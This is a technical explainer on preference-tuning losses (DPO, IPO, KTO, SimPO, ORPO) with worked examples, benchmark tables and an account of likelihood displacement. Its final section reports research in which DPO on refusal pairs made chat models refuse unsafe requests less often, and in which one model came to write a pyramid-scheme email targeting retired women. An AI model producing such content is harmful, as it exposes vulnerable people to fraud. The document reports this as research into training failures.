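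In DPO, β determines how much the policy's probabilities must change to produce a given reward margin between two completions. A margin of 1 corresponds to about 73% of judges choosing the preferred completion. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 10 to produce that margin, which changes the odds between the two completions by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.5, they must differ by 2, which changes the odds by a factor of about 7. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

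A higher β does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model. If 73 of 100 judges prefer one completion and DPO trains on all 100 verdicts, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. With only one verdict per pair, as in most datasets, a larger margin always gives a lower loss. The shrinking weight slows the policy's movement but never stops it, so the distance from the reference model also depends on the number and size of the training steps.

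### What "equivalent to RLHF" assumes

Developers often describe DPO as equivalent to RLHF, and the derivation supports this if human choices follow Bradley–Terry, the comparisons cover the relevant completions, and training reaches the best policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the result in which the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions.

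DPO and the usual reward model both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, so both are affected when judges' preferences don't fit it, for example when they form a cycle.

Poor coverage in the comparison data affects reward-model methods and DPO differently. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, so a model can minimise it by giving the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9, although nobody has judged the third. The formula for π* rules this out because it multiplies each answer's reference probability, which is zero for the third.

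Real language models give every completion some probability, so the example is extreme. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. The reward model also overrated some of them, but PPO applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates during training. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on completions in the dataset.

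The derivation also assumes that the policy can take the form of π*. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible completions, so it cannot set each probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong in a model with only one parameter. Three replies, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. Raising the parameter makes A more likely and B less likely, and changes C little. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the parameter because A is better than C, and this makes B, the best reply, less likely. With β at 10, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97.

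More data of the same kind would not help, since the failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. RLHF with the correct rewards would lower the parameter, because its objective would include the effect on B. The proof covers high values of β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, and does not show how often real models fail this way. Still, it gives developers a reason to check which kinds of completion the comparisons leave out.

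A weak reward model can give DPO the advantage over RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited to represent the ideal solution. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited, and either can do better when both are. In small experiments with GPT-2, Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last few. The results agreed with the theory, although the version of DPO they tested drew new samples during training.

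*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under a further condition, that RLHF's best policy makes every preferred completion more likely than the dispreferred one. That condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the wrong completion and β is high, as in the β = 2 column of the jacket example. But the cancellation of Z does not depend on this condition. When it fails, RLHF's best policy favours the wrong completion too, as the paper acknowledges. The result is more useful as a warning that, under the objective both methods share, a policy can fit the comparisons perfectly and still usually give the reply that judges liked less.

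### PPO and DPO in experiments

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, each at its best setting for sampling randomness. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used for training, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

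In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a substitute for PPO, which samples 128 replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. They had tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings at which it beat the untuned model. DPO did about as well as the substitute or better, which is a good result for a method that needs much less computation. The experiment does not show how well a well-run PPO would have done.

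Xu and colleagues found that PPO's performance depends heavily on how researchers run it. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts before PPO, but only 18.0% after PPO with small batches. It solved 44.4% when they standardised the reward signal within each batch, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy.

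They then compared this improved PPO with DPO on dialogue, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. The gap was larger on a safety dataset. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, an evaluation model judged 55.4% of its answers safe, compared with 99.5% of PPO's. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. DPO was evidently sensitive to a mismatch between the text in its training pairs and the text the model would write.

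Xu and colleagues' most dramatic result came from a set of competitive programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of them, while DPO solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. This result is weaker evidence about preference tuning because the two methods had different information. PPO received rewards from programs that tested the code, which is closer to reinforcement fine-tuning than to preference tuning, while DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

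Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test for general assistants in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on the same preference pairs, using five datasets separately. PPO's average score across six benchmark categories was higher with every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, and the two hardly differed in instruction following. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's for two other categories and for the average.

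| Dataset | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on forum answers) | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (choices by volunteers) | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (choices by hired workers) | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (AI rankings) | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings) | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, averaged over five datasets, but nearly all of that difference comes from one of them, Chatbot Arena. Tuning on that dataset made the model much less safe with either method. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, the choice of method made almost no difference to safety.

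The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 different datasets, its average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. For a company with a limited budget, these results favour spending on better preference pairs before paying for PPO. The results come from 2023 models and from benchmarks that measure tone only indirectly, so they are weaker evidence about which method better teaches a brand voice.

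### Why a separate reward model might help

Where PPO outperforms DPO, the advantage is puzzling, because PPO's reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and cannot add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues investigated this by training open models called Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO's loss throughout, so that the optimiser could not explain any difference. One version learned from the original human comparisons. For the other, the policy wrote 25 new summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on those same comparisons picked the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the second version's summaries to be better, and training on the new pairs also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO.

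Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage, and suggest that it arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task well from limited data, and training against it then narrows the search to policies that are good by a simple standard. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Longer training did not explain the advantage, because both versions took the same number of steps. Having more examples did not seem to explain it either, since adding enough new prompts to almost triple the total barely changed the result.

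Shi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training a policy directly with DPO may be harder than training a reward model. A reward model only has to score the finished text, while DPO has to fit a probability for each token, and the right probability for an early token depends on everything the reference model might write afterwards. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In an artificial two-token task where the reward depends on only k of d possible features, the error of a reward model designed to exploit this shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d/n. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, though this ignores constants. In a test with GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model also did better than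 DPO as the data became scarcer.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one explanation for why DPO's implicit reward is poor at identifying good answers, namely that the model must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The model's implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not produce a single correct route.

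The researchers' explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. They trained several small models to prefer four hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested the models on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always favoured disagreement. Raising the probability of one phrase had apparently lowered the probability of others with the same meaning, because they competed for the same place in the reply.

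The experiment used only eight training replies and tested how the models ranked text, not what they wrote. With a large and varied dataset, the gap was much smaller, but separate reward models still tended to do better on paraphrased and translated answers. The implicit rewards did about as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. The result gives a shop that tunes its assistant with DPO a reason to vary the wording of the courteous replies. If every preferred answer begins "I'm sorry, but", the model may learn the phrase without learning other ways to be courteous.

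## Other loss functions and fresh data

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO, most of which change one part of its loss. The pair from the previous section shows what the changes do. After successful training, the preferred completion had a log-ratio of 2 and the dispreferred one −8, a gap of 10. A wider gap would lower DPO's loss further, so more training on this pair keeps pushing the log-ratios apart.

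### A target for the gap: IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why DPO has no natural stopping point. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another, but the developer asks only two of them. There is a 64% chance that both choose the more popular answer, in which case it wins every comparison in the data. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer that always wins has an infinitely higher reward, so the best policy never gives the other one, however high β is.

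Azar and colleagues trace this to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure success. When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, both in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning counts for 2.31, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, which counts for 2.20. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the chance of winning itself, so the same improvements count for 0.009 and 0.4. IPO keeps the KL penalty and calls its strength τ. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss for a pair is:

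loss = (log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of dispreferred − 1/(2τ))²

With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The worked pair has overshot it, and its loss is 25, the same as before training, when the gap was 0. The next training step would therefore narrow the gap. Disagreement between judges lowers the target. If 73 of 100 judges choose the preferred completion and training includes all 100 verdicts, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.3.

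A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favoured the dispreferred completion strongly enough, a policy can hit the target exactly and still give that completion the higher probability. In the worked pair, the reference model's log-probabilities were −40 for the preferred completion and −38 for the other. A target of 5 turns this deficit of 2 into a lead of 3, which makes the preferred completion about 20 times as likely as the other. With τ at 0.5, the target is only 1, and the preferred completion remains less likely. Developers should check which formula their software uses, because the survey by Raheja and Pochhi gives a target twice as large as the original paper's.

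Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. With three possible answers and a consistent ranking, DPO always learned to give only the top answer, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. IPO does not solve DPO's problem with completions missing from the data. If the comparisons cover two of three answers, the loss determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of the third.

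### Ratings without pairs: KTO

A shop that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has no pairs to give DPO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. They based it on prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) compares each completion's log-ratio with a reference point z:

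loss for a good completion = λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − z))]

loss for a bad completion = λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z − log-ratio))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, respectively. In theory, z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring that would require slow sampling, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, such as the jacket question with a reply about delivery times. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched replies and replaces a negative average with zero.

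Suppose the two completions in the worked pair had come separately, one with a thumbs-up and the other with a thumbs-down. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and z at 0, their losses are 0.45 and 0.31, down from 0.50 at the start. If z has risen to 2, the good completion's loss is back at 0.50, because its log-ratio is no higher than z. Making all sorts of text more likely therefore doesn't reduce the loss on good completions. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes an answer good.

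DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas in KTO an example's influence shrinks as its log-ratio moves far from z in either direction. This protects the model against mislabelled ratings, but it can also keep the model from learning from examples that are correct but hard to learn.

Datasets often have unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad examples for each good one and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be 10 to 15. For preventing toxicity, they suggest, without experimental results, that giving the bad examples more total weight may work better. This fits a use in which one abusive reply can matter more than many pleasant ones.

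In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data came from splitting preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. To check that KTO's results did not depend on the pairs, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. In another test they kept only one completion per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers then beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

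### Average probability per token: SimPO

DPO's implicit reward measures improvement over the reference model, but a deployed model writes according to its own probabilities, with no reference model involved. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO the preferred completion had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses that average as the reward:

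loss = −log σ(β × average for preferred − β × average for dispreferred − γ)

The target margin γ works like the offset described earlier, except that it is the same for every pair. Suppose the completions in the worked pair have 20 and 23 tokens. Their log-probabilities of −38 and −46 then average −1.9 and −2.0 per token. With β at 2, the preferred completion leads by 0.2, well short of a margin of 1, and the loss is about 1.17. The pair gets a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.27 under DPO, so it counts as mostly unlearned under SimPO but mostly learned under DPO. Training continues past the margin because SimPO's loss, unlike IPO's, keeps falling as the lead grows.

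Averaging matters because a longer completion usually has a lower total log-probability. If the reward were the total, a long preferred completion could score higher than a short dispreferred one only if training greatly raised the probability of the long one's tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Removing the margin instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers.

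SimPO needs no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. It also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the trained model still stayed fairly close to the starting one, which they attribute to small training steps and varied data. They acknowledge that without the penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing deteriorates badly.

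### Imitation and preference in one stage: ORPO

Developers normally run SFT before DPO. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used SFT to train a small model to imitate only the answers that judges preferred in a dialogue dataset. The log-probability of the dispreferred answers rose along with that of the preferred ones. SFT could likewise make the curt jacket answer more likely.

Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a small preference term to the SFT loss:

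loss = SFT loss on preferred − λ × log σ(log[odds of preferred / odds of dispreferred])

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the completion's typical probability per token, found by exponentiating the average log-probability. In the worked pair, P is 0.150 for the preferred completion and 0.135 for the dispreferred one, and the ratio of their odds is 1.12. With λ at 0.1, training pushes the dispreferred completion's average log-probability down only about a twentieth as strongly as it pushes the preferred one's up, so ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred completion. Hong and colleagues argue that a minor penalty on the disliked style is enough.

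In their main comparison, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 beat an older OpenAI model's answers 71.8% of the time after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. But when they trained Llama 2 with SFT and DPO, they could not evaluate its output, which suggests that the baseline was badly tuned. Later work also casts doubt on the value of combining the stages. Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they ran SFT first. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, report that ORPO improves when the imitation term is moved into a separate SFT stage and a β setting is added.

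Two other losses also combine preference with imitation. The loss in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) penalises a pair only until the preferred completion's log-probability leads by a set margin. The lead in the worked pair is 8, so with any smaller margin only the imitation term would still have an effect. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), developed for machine translation, keeps the form of DPO's loss but drops the reference model and adds an imitation term. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), it raised one automatic quality score for Chinese-to-English translation from 78.8 to 80.0.

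### Training on fresh completions

All these losses can run on a fixed set of completions, collected before training starts. On-policy training uses completions from the model itself, and iterative training collects new ones as the model changes. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more completions for each prompt.
2. A judge, usually a reward model, compares them. If there are several, the best and worst form a pair.
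3. DPO or another loss updates the policy on the new pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the completions for the next round and often becomes the new reference model.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a version of this procedure with two answers per prompt. PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers, picks the better one, and each round uses the latest version of the policy as the reference model. Calling a judge throughout training is expensive, especially if the judge is a person. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with older data.

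Fresh completions help because a fixed dataset contains no examples of mistakes that appear only during training. In Geng and colleagues' bold-heading experiment, for example, no pair had anywhere near the 81 headings the model ended up writing, so nothing in the data marked that many as bad. A judge who saw the model's new answers after a short first round could have rejected those with too many headings before the number grew further.

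Sampling works less well for rare mistakes. If an assistant insults a customer once in 1,000 replies, five samples for a prompt have only a 0.5% chance of including an insult. On-policy training should therefore correct a gushing tone more easily than occasional abuse, unless the developer uses prompts that tend to provoke abuse. On-policy training also depends on the judge, because each round reinforces any behavior the judge wrongly rewards.

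Resetting the reference model also risks letting small changes accumulate, because each round holds the policy near its latest version rather than the original. If the worked pair appeared in three rounds of IPO and reached the target gap of 5 each time, its gap measured against the original reference model would be 15.

Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result in favour of fresh data. To be sure of finding the best policy, DPO and IPO need data that cover the completions of every policy they might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's completions. The survey also describes a hybrid that computes the DPO loss on old pairs and the KL penalty on new samples. The hybrid would address the failure that Xu and colleagues demonstrated with unjudged answers.

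Experiments support using fresh data, though none of them involves tone. One is Swamy and colleagues' summarisation study, described earlier. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared algorithms on mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on GSM8K after online reinforcement learning and 49.1% after DPO on a fixed dataset. The advantage disappeared on a harder set of problems.

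The quality of the samples matters too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, and that deliberately selecting good samples improves DPO's results considerably. Meng and colleagues got much better results when a stronger reward model ranked the same kind of on-policy samples. Hong and colleagues trained the same model with the same settings on two versions of UltraFeedback. The cleaned version raised the model's win rate from 87.9% to 91.4% on an older edition of AlpacaEval, but only from 11.3% to 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a gain smaller than the margin of error. These results are compatible with Geng and colleagues' finding that the difference within a pair matters more than the quality of the preferred completion, since a better judge also finds clearer differences.

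### Preferences that no score can represent

With fresh samples, training can also drop the assumption that every completion has a single reward. Suppose reply A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first, because A wins most often overall. But a policy that always gave A would lose 60% of comparisons against one that always gave C.

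Game-theoretic methods look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, known as a Nash equilibrium. In this example, ignoring any KL penalty, that policy gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. Against that mixture, A, B and C each win exactly half of their comparisons. C gets the most weight because it is the only reply that beats A, even though it wins fewer comparisons than A overall.

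IPO is already close to this approach. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO maximises the policy's chance of beating a fixed opponent, which is whatever wrote the comparison data. If the data come from the current policy, the opponent improves along with it. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes earlier work showing that IPO on such data is equivalent to seeking a Nash equilibrium by self-play. A variant, IPO-MD, samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, which limits how far the policy moves.

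These methods suit preferences that form cycles, and there is little evidence that judgments of tone or toxicity do. The solution may also be awkward for a company, because an assistant that alternates between three ways of speaking may be unbeatable in comparisons but lack a consistent brand voice.

### How much the choice of loss matters

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other losses on AlpacaEval 2, tuning the settings for each loss. For the "base" columns below, they ran SFT themselves and used existing preference pairs. For the "instruct" columns, they started from released chat models and generated new pairs from those models. The figures are win rates in per cent, corrected for length.

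| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

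SimPO did best in every column, and all the other alternatives in the table did worse than DPO. SimPO's inventors ran the comparison, so it is stronger evidence about those other alternatives than about SimPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who were not promoting a new method, compared losses on chat and summarisation tasks, testing at least six values of β and four learning rates for each, and repeated the comparison on mathematics. After this tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse. Results depended most on whether a loss uses the gap between two completions, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or scores each one separately. Whether the score used a reference model or odds made little difference. Differences between losses appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

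Li varied the size of the model as well as the loss. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K training problems, using the same software for every method. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each of two models solved.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
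| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last place to first. Li also trained the smaller model five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO. None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. This does not prove that the losses are equivalent, since ORPO scored about four points above DPO, although the difference was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. The ranking at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain, because a software bug had made repeated runs identical, and Li reran only smaller models after fixing it.

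SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li reports a β of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. At Li's settings, the average log-probabilities of the two completions must differ by 5 to reach the margin, so the typical token in the preferred completion must be about 150 times as likely as in the other. At the recommended settings, the required difference is between 0.2 and 0.75. However, Li's settings worked well for the larger model, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

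The same β has different effects in different losses, so it is easy to make an unfair comparison by accident. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, mostly sets β to 5 in a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the completion's length. In the worked pair, that gives a margin of about 2.2, compared with 1.0 for ordinary DPO at 0.1, so the two settings are much closer than they look. The learning rate also needs separate tuning for each model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found, in a search on one dataset, that the best rate for DPO was six times as high for Llama 3 as for Qwen 2.5. KTO typically needs a rate two to ten times DPO's, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues.

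Li ranks model size far above everything else, at about 50 points, compared with about 1 point for the loss. The first figure exaggerates what size contributes to preference tuning, because the score already rises from 19.6% for the smallest model to 75.8% for the largest before any tuning. Answer format also affects the scores. The untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored only 10.7% because it often wrote answers in the wrong format, but it scored 62.9% under more lenient marking. Outside the training task, the loss made almost no difference, and the smaller models' averages on three general benchmarks were within half a point of one another.

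The tuned comparisons, together with Ivison and colleagues' results on the importance of data, support starting with DPO and working on the preference pairs, β and the learning rate before trying another loss. The form of the data can be a better reason to switch. A shop with thousands of thumbs-down ratings and no pairs can use KTO directly, regardless of how KTO ranks on mathematics problems. None of these comparisons measured brand voice or toxicity, so they cannot show which loss is best for either.

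## Side effects: lost probability, longer answers, less variety

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. In the worked example, the reference model gave the preferred completion a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −38, and β was 0.1. The first row below shows the successful outcome described earlier, and the second shows another outcome with the same gap.

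| Policy's log-probabilities (preferred, dispreferred) | Log-ratios | Loss | Preferred completion | Dispreferred completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −38, −46 | 2, −8 | 0.313 | 7 times more likely than at the start | 3,000 times less likely |
| −44, −52 | −4, −14 | 0.313 | 55 times less likely | 1.2 million times less likely |

Preference tuning can make the preferred completion less likely during training, even as its lead over the dispreferred one grows. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the preferred completion's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the dispreferred completion's falls throughout.

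The probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1, so when some fall, others must rise. A single completion of ordinary length has very little probability to begin with. A log-probability of −40, for example, is about four chances in a billion billion. The fall still matters because completions with similar meanings tend to move together. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports an experiment in which one update on a pair also raised the likelihood of paraphrases of the preferred answer and barely affected unrelated text. If all the courteous ways of refusing a return lose probability together, some other kind of reply becomes more common.

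Some decline in the probability of preferred completions is normal. Developers often apply SFT to these completions first, so they resemble the reference model's own output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own output equals the negative of a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves. In the paper's experiments, answers improved at first while the preferred completions became less likely, and got worse only after that probability fell past a certain point.

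### The one-token experiments

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In the simplest case they tested, they asked models whether they would make a given statement, allowing only one-token answers. After SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps.

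| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

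When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" in lower case, which is a separate token. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Training with IPO instead of DPO had similar effects.

The paper's appendix shows that the wrong answers were mostly temporary. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps. By step 100, variants of "no" had gained probability instead. In the Gemma "No" and Llama "Sure" runs, the preferred token ended well above its starting probability. However, real training usually uses each pair only a few times, so the early steps may be more relevant.

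Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to how models represent tokens. Before writing each token, a model computes a list of numbers called its internal state. It also stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the dispreferred token's list.

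Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. With invented values, "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 2) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1). Moving the internal state by that amount has these effects:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −3 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Never | −5 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
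| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

"No" has extended its lead over "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and what remains pushes the model towards agreement. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists. Razin and colleagues prove that this change alone cannot lower the preferred token's probability in the one-token case, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

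### Measuring similarity with CHES

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the model's internal states over every position in the preferred completion, and S₋ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then:

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high score means this model represents the two completions similarly, even if their wording differs.

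To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and trained three models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the group's CHES score, the more the probability of the preferred completions fell, and this always held. In the lowest-scoring groups, their probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other did not predict displacement, so a developer cannot find the risky pairs just by looking for similar wording.

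Because CHES adds up internal states, it also depends on answer length. Pairs with a short preferred answer and a long dispreferred one tend to score high. The researchers used a length-corrected version to filter data.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and kept 85% for training. Each model generated two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers got the same label, a small reward model picked the better one.

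DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one example, Llama originally gave two refusals when asked for an email promoting a pyramid scheme to retired women. After training on pairs of refusals like these, it wrote the email.

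The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training lowered the probability of both. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

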